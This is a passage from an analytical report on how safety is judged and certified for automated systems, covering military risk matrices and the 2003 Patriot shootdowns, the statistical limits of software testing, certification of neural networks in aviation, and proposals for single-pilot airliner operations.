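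Engineers first rate the severity of the worst credible accident. "Catastrophic" includes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes a permanent partial disability or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. "Marginal" covers injuries that cost someone at least a day's work, and "negligible" covers anything less. They then estimate how likely the accident is during the life of one item, such as a launcher, and look up the combination of severity and likelihood.

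| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

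Under Pentagon policy, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk needs the approval of the executive responsible for a group of programmes, and a high risk needs the approval of the service's head of acquisition. The official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to the hazard. A representative of the weapon's users must also agree to accepting a serious or high risk, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. If accidents later show that the risk is greater than expected, officials have to accept it again at its new level. If engineers remove the hazard altogether, they classify it as "eliminated".

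The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how the matrix would work. Two fatal false engagements among about 60 batteries in a single campaign amount to roughly 3% per battery. The matrix would class that as "probable" and "catastrophic", which makes the risk high. Had the Army known this rate, it would have needed a very senior official to accept the risk in writing, and that requirement would have been harder to overlook than warnings buried in test reports. The official could still have accepted the risk, because the matrix doesn't prohibit anything.

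The categories are also very broad. A fatal accident with a probability of 1 in 2,000 gets the same rating as one with a probability of 1 in 900,000. The top severity category begins with a single death, so it covers both killing one soldier and shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board. The user who has to agree is the force that operates the weapon, and no one represents airline passengers. For Patriot, that force is the Army, whose soldiers the battery protects, while the people most exposed to a false engagement are the aircrews of other services and allies.

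### Why an hourly rate suits weapons badly

An hourly limit makes sense for airliners because their work changes little from one flight to the next. A missile battery may operate for years without encountering an enemy and then require hundreds of decisions in a month. If all 60 Patriot batteries had operated continuously for the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, they would have made one fatal false engagement per 21,600 hours. If each battery had also run for 2,000 hours a year during the previous ten years without firing, including those hours would improve the rate to about one per 620,000 hours, although the danger to aircraft over Iraq would have been the same.

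Counting mistakes per friendly flight or per engagement avoids that problem. But enemies adapt, so a low error rate in one campaign is weak evidence that the rate will be low in the next.

A limit on false engagements also doesn't count the deaths caused by holding fire. The next table includes both kinds of deaths for the three invented settings used earlier to illustrate Patriot's errors. It assumes 41,000 friendly flights, two deaths for each friendly aircraft shot down and 20 for each missile that gets through, and that the battery fires at every alarm and always hits.

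| Setting | Expected deaths with no missiles | With 9 missiles | With 900 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 41 | 43 | 221 |
| Middle | 8 | 17 | 908 |
| Strict | 1 | 37 | 3,601 |

A different setting is best in each column. A fixed limit of one false engagement per campaign would force the commander to use the strict setting, which is right if no missiles come and disastrous if 900 do. The commander can't know in advance how many will come, but can revise the estimate as the war develops. It would therefore be better to set limits for particular threat levels, and require a new decision when the threat changes, than to set one rate for the life of the weapon.

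This flexibility is risky because a commander may loosen the rules too far after an attack gets through. A fixed limit at least protects friendly aircraft and airliners from that reaction, which is a good reason to keep some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on automatic fire into an open civil air route.

### Better than the average human

A simpler proposal is to accept a machine as soon as it makes fewer fatal errors than the average person doing the same job. There is a real moral argument for this rule, because if a machine would kill 50 people a year where human operators kill 100, each year of delay leads to 50 more deaths. Zeckhauser and Viscusi note that people tend to weigh harm caused by action too heavily relative to harm caused by inaction. Refusing a safer machine because it sometimes kills seems to be an example.

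A fair test would compare the proposed machine's accident rate with that of the best practical alternative, which may be a person and a machine together. An average across all pilots includes tired and inexperienced ones, but the machine might replace a well-trained airline crew, whose record already reflects help from TCAS, terrain warnings and envelope protection.

Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Suppose human operators at an air defence base miss enough attackers that ten soldiers a year die, but never shoot down an airliner. An automatic system reduces the soldiers' deaths to four a year but causes an average of three deaths a year among airline passengers. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, so the system passes a test based only on the total. But the passengers now bear a risk they didn't have before, get no protection in return, and probably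 don't know about it. Starr's and Fischhoff's findings both suggest that the public would object. I think it would be right to, because the base could reduce the passengers' risk by closing the airspace or requiring an operator's approval near air routes.

Auto-GCAS passes the same test without this difficulty, because the pilot who might die in a faulty recovery is also the person the system is meant to save. It has to outperform a pilot who may be unconscious.

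An average also doesn't show whether errors happen separately or together. If 1,000 batteries face a large raid and each human crew has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, about ten crews will make one, and almost certainly no more than 25. If every battery instead runs the same software, with a 0.5% chance that the enemy has found a signal that fools it, the expected number of mistakes falls to five, half the crews' average. But the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A commander could reasonably prefer ten scattered mistakes to a 1 in 200 chance of losing the whole defence at once.

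Performing better than the average human is a sensible minimum for an automated system, but it isn't enough to justify handing over the decision. The system should also not leave any group exposed to its risks much worse off without a strong reason. Its users need a way to limit the damage if every copy fails at once, such as a backup with a different design or crews who can still fight without the software.

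## How a system is shown to be safe enough, and why learned software is harder

Regulators want each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, but no manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check. Engineers therefore rely mostly on evidence of how carefully they designed and built the system. That evidence is harder to produce for learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

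### The limit of testing

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the system and count the failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when r is 3/n. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that:

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, engineers need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One unit running day and night would take about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years, and airlines would retire the aircraft long before then. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, the count restarts whenever engineers change the software.

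Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, used this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that using two separately written programs doesn't solve the problem. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program for 300,000 hours is practical, but checking accurately enough that their failures are independent would take about as long as testing the pair together. Knight and Leveson had found in 1986 that 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

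Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an engineer starts with no strong opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only about an even chance it will run another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the failure rate is one in a billion must have been nearly as confident before it began.

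A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, would get through 3 billion hours in less than three and a half years, but the results would apply only to the conditions that the programmers thought to simulate. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had this weakness because they left out the failed vane.

Years of airline service don't provide enough evidence that a system meets the one-in-a-billion limit either. The flaw that made Qantas Flight 72 pitch down caused one known upset in more than 28 million flight hours. At 95% confidence, that record shows only that the flaw causes fewer than about one upset per 6 million flight hours. This bound is about 170 times looser than the limit.

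### Evidence about the process

Manufacturers start with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and rate the result from "minor" to "catastrophic". They then draw fault trees, diagrams that trace a dangerous outcome back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and divide the permitted probability of that outcome among the parts.

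Engineers can estimate a hardware part's failure rate from tests and service records, but they normally don't assign one to software. Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on finding and correcting mistakes during development. The software's design assurance level, which follows from the hazard analysis, determines how rigorous that development must be. The main standard is DO-178C (2011), which both the FAA and EASA accept.

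| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in a decision, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement at least once |
| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Most of these objectives depend on traceable requirements. Suppose a flight control computer must ignore any vane that differs from the other two by more than 5 degrees for a full second. Engineers break this into more detailed requirements, programmers write code for each one, and testers write tests from the requirements. Reviewers trace each requirement to its code and tests, and trace the code and tests back to the requirements. If a requirement has no code, the programmers have forgotten something.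 If some code has no requirement, it might do something nobody intended, so the manufacturer has to remove or justify it. At the higher levels, many of these checks have to be done by someone who didn't write the requirement, code or test being checked.

This is evidence about the development process, and it doesn't measure how often the finished program will fail. There is no accepted figure for how much more reliable Level A software is than Level C. The process also can't correct a bad requirement. MCAS did what its specification called for, so tracing the code perfectly to that specification would not have made the aircraft safer. A mistake in the hazard analysis can also give software too low a rating, and the software then gets less scrutiny.

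Manufacturers add independent channels to limit the harm from faults that the process misses, and regulators watch for incidents after the aircraft enters service. This monitoring led to the A320 order of November 2025. The whole arrangement's very good record in airliners is a better argument for it than any calculation of software reliability.

### Why learned software fits badly

A neural network, the most common learned component, is a large set of simple calculations linked by numbers called weights. Developers supply examples with the correct answers, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match those answers, without anyone writing a rule for what a runway or a road sign looks like.

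DO-178C assumes that people wrote the software to meet stated requirements. Slides from the committee writing a new standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast conventional software with neural networks. People design conventional software for other people to read, and can trace its source code to the functions it has to perform. A machine produces a network's design, and people can't read it directly or trace its details to those functions. A tester could still run every line of the network's code, since most of it only multiplies and adds, but this would reveal almost nothing. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect the sign in rain".

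A network that has finished training gives the same output every time it receives exactly the same input. But a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, and engineers can't be sure that a network that is right about one picture will be right about a very similar one. People often describe this problem as randomness, and the EUROCAE committee's own web page, *WG-114*, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Pai's account is more accurate for a trained network.

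They can be even less sure about conditions missing from the training data. Developers therefore have to define the conditions in which the component may operate, which regulators call its operational design domain. For a landing camera, these might include height, distance, weather, time of day and type of runway. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that such definitions are often incomplete. Engineers can usually state the range of each variable, but it is almost impossible to specify in advance how the variables affect one another, especially through the weather.

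EASA wants test data to cover the whole domain, but the number of combinations grows very quickly as variables are added. With ten ranges for each variable, four variables give 10,000 combinations and twelve give a trillion. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to make this manageable for a simplified collision-avoidance system. They divided the relative altitude into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives about 6.1 million combinations. They then used the physics of an encounter to rule out combinations that could not lead to a collision, which cut the number to be checked by roughly 60%. A camera image has no comparably short list of variables. Stefani and colleagues also caution that testing every region doesn't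 guarantee correct behaviour, because the one case tested in a region may not reveal a fault there.

### The regulators' answers so far

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. At Level 0, a system gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, and at Level 2, it decides or acts by itself under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

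These levels describe how work is divided between people and the AI, not how dangerous a failure would be. A collision-avoidance system that only advises the pilot would probably be at Level 1, yet a wrong instruction could destroy two airliners. A manufacturer therefore needs the hazard analysis as well as the AI level.

EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 adds what it calls learning assurance to the usual development process. The developer has to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, estimate how well the trained model will handle new inputs, test whether small changes to an input disrupt the result, and check the model again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. EASA concedes that mathematical limits on a large network's errors are usually too loose to be useful. The guidance also requires a workable role for the crew, and EASA accepts that placing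 a person "in the loop" is not enough.

The guidance isn't legally binding. EASA's first proposed rules on AI set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) announced that its newest draft guidance extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

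The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is shorter and more general. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency thought it needed a new approach because certification normally assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Airways Magazine explains that the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and build on experience. Its roadmap set no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA's does, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

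The most detailed guidance on showing that learned aviation software is safe enough should come from ARP6983/ED-324, a standard from the joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment. The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excluded any component above Level C, so a manufacturer could not use it for software whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

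| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | In use since March 2024 |
| EASA guidance extended to Level 3 | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Proposal of November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September |
| FAA roadmap | First version, July 2024 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft; publication due on 31 December 2026, after an earlier target of June |

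The Level C limit is sensible for the new standard's first edition, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a network could ever do a job like that of an airliner's flight control computers.

### A safety net for a neural network

One way to use a network in a more critical role is to keep all its mistakes from reaching the pilot. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach at the German Aerospace Center on simplified versions of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS.

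ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that engineers calculate in advance. For each combination of positions, speeds and time to closest approach, the table scores every possible instruction, and the system issues the highest-scoring one. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can learn to reproduce the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

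The safety net is a list of those wrong entries:

1. Engineers train the network on every point in the table.
2. They run the network on every point again and compare its choice with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the table's answer in a list of exceptions.
4. In flight, the computer searches the list first, and uses the network only if the list has no entry for that situation.

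Engineers normally hold back some data to check that a network hasn't merely memorised its training examples. Here the network is meant to memorise them, so Christensen and colleagues trained and tested it on the same complete set.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
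| Size of the exception list | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the exceptions in place, the combined system matches the table at every point, and a less accurate network only makes the list of exceptions longer. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs one about every second. Researchers had already proved particular properties of similar networks, such as never giving a certain kind of bad advice. Those proofs did not show that a network agreed with the whole table, and the calculations they require become impractical as networks grow.

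The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes needed for a fuller version of ACAS X, although their own tables are much smaller. A plain table that stored only the chosen instruction for each point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than the safety nets take in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain table, but they have not built that version. The method could save more at full scale, where the tables have up to 10,000 times as many points, but the network in a real system would also have to learn more complicated advice.

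The guarantee is limited too, because it covers only the points in the table, and the computer rounds every real situation to the nearest one. An earlier safety net, which Damour and colleagues described in 2021, guaranteed agreement with the table across the continuous regions between the points, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The new horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 120 knots), which is slower than most airliners fly on final approach. Unlike TCAS, neither version coordinates its advice with the other aircraft. "Correct" also means only that the answer agrees with the table, so if the engineers misjudged how quickly pilots respond, the safety net will reproduce the error.

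The method's main limitation is that it needs a complete table of correct answers. Engineers worked one out for collision avoidance without using a network, but they don't have one for recognising a runway in fog, which is the sort of task they most want networks to do.

For those tasks, a simple rule can sometimes replace the table. If a network estimates the runway's position from a camera, conventional software could compare the estimate with satellite navigation and reject it if the two are more than 50 metres apart. Engineers can trace and test that rule in the ordinary way. It would catch large errors but not small ones, and it would reject a good estimate if the satellite signal were wrong.

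### From a model's errors to the system's safety

If there is no table and no adequate rule, engineers must decide how many mistakes a network may make. Pai works this out for a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. A camera takes 12 pictures as the aircraft approaches, and a network checks each one for the sign. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six pictures, so it fails if the network misses it in seven or more.

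The pilots should see the sign anyway, so the hazard analysis rates a failure of the warning as minor. From that rating, Pai derives a limit of one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations. If each picture is an independent chance of a miss with probability p, the chance of missing the sign is:

P(7 or more misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

At p = 0.124, the result is exactly at the limit. Pai therefore sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about one missed sign in 20,000. A network would be good enough for this job even if it missed a tenth of its pictures. Pai calculates that developers would need at least 26,393 independent test pictures to confirm its error rate with a suitable margin.

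This is better than choosing an accuracy target because it sounds high, but its weak point is the assumption that errors in different pictures are independent. Twelve pictures of one sign, taken seconds apart in the same light, are nearly the same picture. Suppose low sun makes the network miss one sign in ten in all twelve pictures, and it never misses the others. Its error rate per picture is still 0.1, but it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The formula would even allow a network that misses 2% of pictures to meet a limit of one in a billion, which is good reason to be suspicious of using it this way.

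Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are not independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and wants developers to verify them with realistic sequences. For this warning system they could do so directly, because 15,000 approaches to a sign without a miss would show a miss rate below one in 5,000. Such a test is possible only because the failure is minor, and a catastrophic failure would again require 3 billion hours of testing. The analysis also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like the sign.

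### What carries over to weapons

Armed forces can use most of the same process. A hazard analysis of an air defence battery would list false engagements and missed attackers, and engineers can trace the conventional parts of its software to requirements. Tests provide weaker evidence than they do for aircraft, because live firings are expensive and the enemy's newest missiles are seldom available as targets. Combat also provides few results. Patriot apparently stopped all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in Iraq in 2003, but at 95% confidence that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

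Measuring the risk of false engagements takes still more data. To show that a battery would fire on fewer than one friendly flight in 100,000, its operators would need about 300,000 friendly flights without a mistake, seven times as many as the coalition made in that campaign. An army could collect some of this evidence cheaply by disconnecting the launchers and letting the computer classify ordinary air traffic. But airliners in peacetime fly steadily and usually have working transponders, so the test would include few cases like the Tornado's.

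Limited tests can still find serious faults, as Patriot's did before 2003.

An enemy undermines the statistics more fundamentally, because the 3/n calculation assumes that future inputs will resemble those in the test, and the enemy will try to make sure that they don't. If a network misreads one input in 10,000, testing with random inputs will rarely reveal the error, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time. Researchers have known since about 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition network give a wrong answer. When the enemy changes tactics, engineers may have to retrain the network, and then much of the earlier test evidence no longer applies.

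The aviation work is little help with this. The first edition of ARP6983 leaves out information security, and an enemy would use decoys to try to break Pai's assumption that nothing else resembles the sign.

A complete safety net is impossible for target recognition, because a jet and a missile can briefly produce the same track, and no table could give the right response for both. Simple rules are better suited to weapons. C-RAM, for example, already blocks firing automatically near a tracked friendly aircraft, and this rule would work the same way if a neural network chose the targets. Engineers can verify such a rule without understanding the network, but it protects only aircraft that the system has correctly identified as friendly.

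## Whether airliners can fly with one pilot or none

Large airliners have flown with two pilots for about four decades. Airbus now wants one pilot to fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, and researchers are studying flights with only one pilot on board, or none. Each step would remove someone who can catch mistakes and take over in an emergency. Supporters therefore have to show that automation, or people on the ground, can do those jobs at least as well.

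### From five people to two

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit could hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better voice radio removed the need for a radio operator by letting the pilots talk to controllers themselves. Inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its accelerations, then replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines and electrical supply, remained until computers could monitor those systems and alert the pilots to faults.

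American pilots' unions fought hardest to keep the flight engineer. In 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a third crew member and threatened a national strike. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, led by former FAA head John McLucas, and the union agreed to abide by its findings.

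The task force reported that July. Smaller jets such as the Boeing 737 and earlier DC-9s had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, and their accident records showed no safety benefit from a third crew member. The task force also accepted the FAA's finding that two people could handle the DC-9-80's workload. It concluded that the plane did not need a third crew member for safety, and that the same could be true of the new jets then in development. Boeing redesigned the 767's cockpit for two pilots, and flight engineers gradually disappeared from airliners.

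Removing the flight engineer is a weaker precedent for smaller crews than their supporters think. The task force could compare years of accident records, but no large airliner has a record of flying passengers with one pilot. Removing the engineer also left two pilots who could check each other's work, and either could land the aircraft if the other collapsed.

### The plan for solo cruise

Airlines carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest. They usually assign two pilots to flights of up to eight hours, three to flights of eight to 12 hours, and four to longer ones, according to Diario Libre's *El empuje por automatizar los aviones para eliminar las posiciones de pilotos* (2026). If one pilot could fly alone during cruise, a crew of two might cover some routes that now need three.

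Forbes reports that Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to look into smaller crews, and that Airbus later worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to begin solo cruise by 2025. AviTrader (2023) reported that an EASA official considered the A350, and potentially the Boeing 787 and 777X, suitable because they exceed the minimum certification standards.

EASA also commissioned a study from NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, which worked with its German counterpart, DLR. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compared solo cruise with two-pilot flight in about 25 scenarios, including engine failure, fire, a sick passenger and loss of cabin pressure. The study drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and equipment failures,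 and the other used an A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep.

In the version tested, the resting pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes. This included time to wake up, a 15-minute recovery period in which the pilot took no part in decisions, and a briefing from the pilot who had been flying. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

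### Noticing that the lone pilot is ill

If a pilot collapses today, the other one usually notices, but subtle problems take longer to spot. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulator study in which pilots pretended to be slightly incapacitated. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and a minute and a half on average.

No available instrument detects an incapacitated pilot as well as a co-pilot, who can notice sweating, a change of skin colour or an illogical action, and can ask a question. Cameras that track the eyes may detect drowsiness, but sunglasses or poor light can interfere with them. Pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes that measure the heart or brain. A computer could check for odd control inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods in cruise. It could also prompt the pilot to press a button regularly, as some trains do, though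 designers would have to prevent false alarms and distraction.

A flight attendant could also check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. If pilots fell ill at random moments, the attendant would find them after seven and a half minutes on average, about five times as long as a co-pilot took to notice in the simulator. The attendant might miss subtle signs of illness, and many cargo flights carry no attendants.

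### Fatigue and waking from sleep

Sleepiness incapacitates pilots much more often than collapse does. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying alone also said they were bored throughout.

Tired pilots are a problem in two-pilot cockpits too. Brémont (2026), in *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l'alerte des cockpits*, reports a survey of almost 7,200 European pilots, published on 26 October 2026. Nearly three in four said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit at least once in the previous four weeks. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* attributes the survey to the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions. The ECA campaigns on fatigue, and tired pilots may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could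 be lower.

This evidence partly supports both sides. Having one pilot fly the cruise phase would give pilots more chances to sleep, though Rutten and colleagues could not say whether they would be better rested. It would also leave no second pilot at the controls to notice if the first dozed off.

The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup at first, because people who have just woken think less clearly. Earlier research suggests this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The recovery period in the experiments was 15 minutes, and many pilots found even that hard to observe. They thought it unrealistic for a captain who had just woken to stay out of an emergency, although people judge their own alertness badly just after waking.

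The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. This result is mildly encouraging, but few crews took part. The crew had also ended the solo period for another reason before the fire began, so the pilot who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

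Loss of cabin pressure would leave much less time. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues could not establish whether this was feasible. The aircraft could begin an emergency descent automatically, but if the pilot flying alone also failed to put on a mask, both pilots could be unconscious.

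### The missing second opinion

In one simulated flight, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the choice until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. One case is too little evidence to estimate how often such errors happen, but a colleague can catch this kind of error and an equipment monitor may miss it. A computer can check that a runway is long enough more easily than it can judge whether a pilot has sensibly weighed the weather, the patient's condition and the available hospitals.

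The simulator flights also suggested that calling the other pilot back early could reduce the risk. Pilots who expected the medical problem to get worse and called early had a lower workload than those who waited. But the lone pilot must recognise early that help will be needed, and Rutten and colleagues could not give detailed criteria for that decision.

A lone pilot may also need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and the solo period lasted two and a half hours. The lone pilot has to stay strapped in because the aircraft might hit turbulence. A pilot who cannot wait would have to leave the controls to someone who may still be half asleep.

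### Unproven is different from unsafe

EASA accepted the conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". NLR did not measure a higher accident rate, and could not have done so with a few simulated flights. Even 100 flights without a serious error would show, at 95% confidence, only that such errors happen on fewer than about 3% of flights.

The manufacturers had also withheld many details of their proposed equipment. Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that they could not judge systems for briefing the returning pilot or detecting incapacitation because they did not know how these would work. Airbus could therefore remove some of the uncertainty by publishing its designs and test results.

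Rutten and colleagues found that existing monitors are slower and less accurate than a second pilot at detecting incapacitation, and that no technical or procedural substitute exists for cross-checking. Unless a manufacturer solves both problems, there is good reason to expect solo cruise to be somewhat more dangerous, though nobody can say by how much. EASA did not need to show that the idea was unsafe before declining to proceed, because an equivalence test requires the manufacturer to supply the proof.

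EASA now plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit" for two pilots that would reduce their workload, monitor their alertness and detect incapacitation. EASA would consider smaller crews only if this equipment improves safety on ordinary flights. This order is sensible because, over many thousands of flights, airlines could compare the monitor's alarms with what the second pilot noticed, without relying on the monitor for safety.

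### The manufacturers and the unions

Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already automate most of the work in cruise, and that better automation could handle the rest. The aims listed in a 2022 Airbus presentation included managing pilot drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload and making the aircraft more resilient to failures. These are the right problems to work on, but listing them does not show that Airbus has solved them.

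Pilots' unions oppose the idea almost entirely. According to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, the German union Vereinigung Cockpit rejects a one-person cockpit in any phase of flight and says supporters have not proved that it would reduce fatigue. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes Juan-Carlos Lozano of the ECA, who called the push to let one pilot fly alone during cruise "commercially driven" and said it did not address any safety gap.

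Lozano is probably right about the motive. Diario Libre says pilots account for up to 10% of an airline's costs and suggests that solo cruise could save a long-haul carrier 2% to 3% of its operating costs. Rutten and colleagues expected no such benefit because they assumed that European limits on pilots' working hours would not change. Any large saving therefore depends on regulators letting a crew of two work longer days.

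A commercial motive doesn't make a proposal unsafe, and the unions also have jobs to protect. Airlines had commercial reasons for removing flight engineers too.

The dispute limited how openly the researchers could discuss their work. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the ECA and the airlines' association IATA joined the group that advised the project. But Rouwhorst (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, records that EASA asked the researchers in September 2023 to stop promoting their website, and later kept them away from public conferences because the subject was sensitive. EASA published the results, but both sides might have trusted them more if the project had been less secretive.

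### One pilot for the whole flight

Small aircraft already fly with one pilot, and EASA has certified a few light jets, such as the HondaJet, to do so. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for these aircraft partly because fewer people can die in a crash.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives American figures for 1980 to 1989. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. However, these smaller aircraft had none of today's automatic landing systems, and incidents that ended harmlessly may have been less likely to be recorded.

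The rule that aviation doctors use for pilots' health shows how much the second pilot contributes. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a crew of two if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year. The reasoning takes three steps:

- A 1% yearly risk is roughly one in a million per hour, or 10⁻⁶.
- Only about a tenth of a flight is close enough to take-off or landing for a collapse to be immediately dangerous.
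- Even then, the other pilot should fail to recover the aircraft only about once in 100 times.

Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹, or one crash in a billion hours. With one pilot on board and no backup, every incapacitation would eventually cause a crash, so the crash rate for a pilot at the 1% limit would be one in a million hours. An automatic system would have to save 999 of every 1,000 such flights to return the rate to one in a billion.

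Actual collapses are rarer than the rule permits. Rutten and colleagues quote a rate of 0.45 per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a system that saved about 98% of the flights on which a pilot collapsed would be enough. But partial incapacitation is far more common. Pilots in their survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe fatigue. Some of these pilots could still have flown safely, so the figure is not a crash rate. But a backup designed only for an unconscious pilot would miss most cases of incapacitation.

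Researchers have proposed several replacements for the second pilot.

| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| None: fly today's airliners with one pilot | Would not match the safety of a crew of two |
| A trained flight attendant or other staff member | Has to be on every flight and stay in practice |
| Automation on board | Has to cope with emergencies that its designers did not foresee |
| A pilot on the ground who helps several flights when needed | Depends on a secure radio link, and may be bored until an emergency begins |
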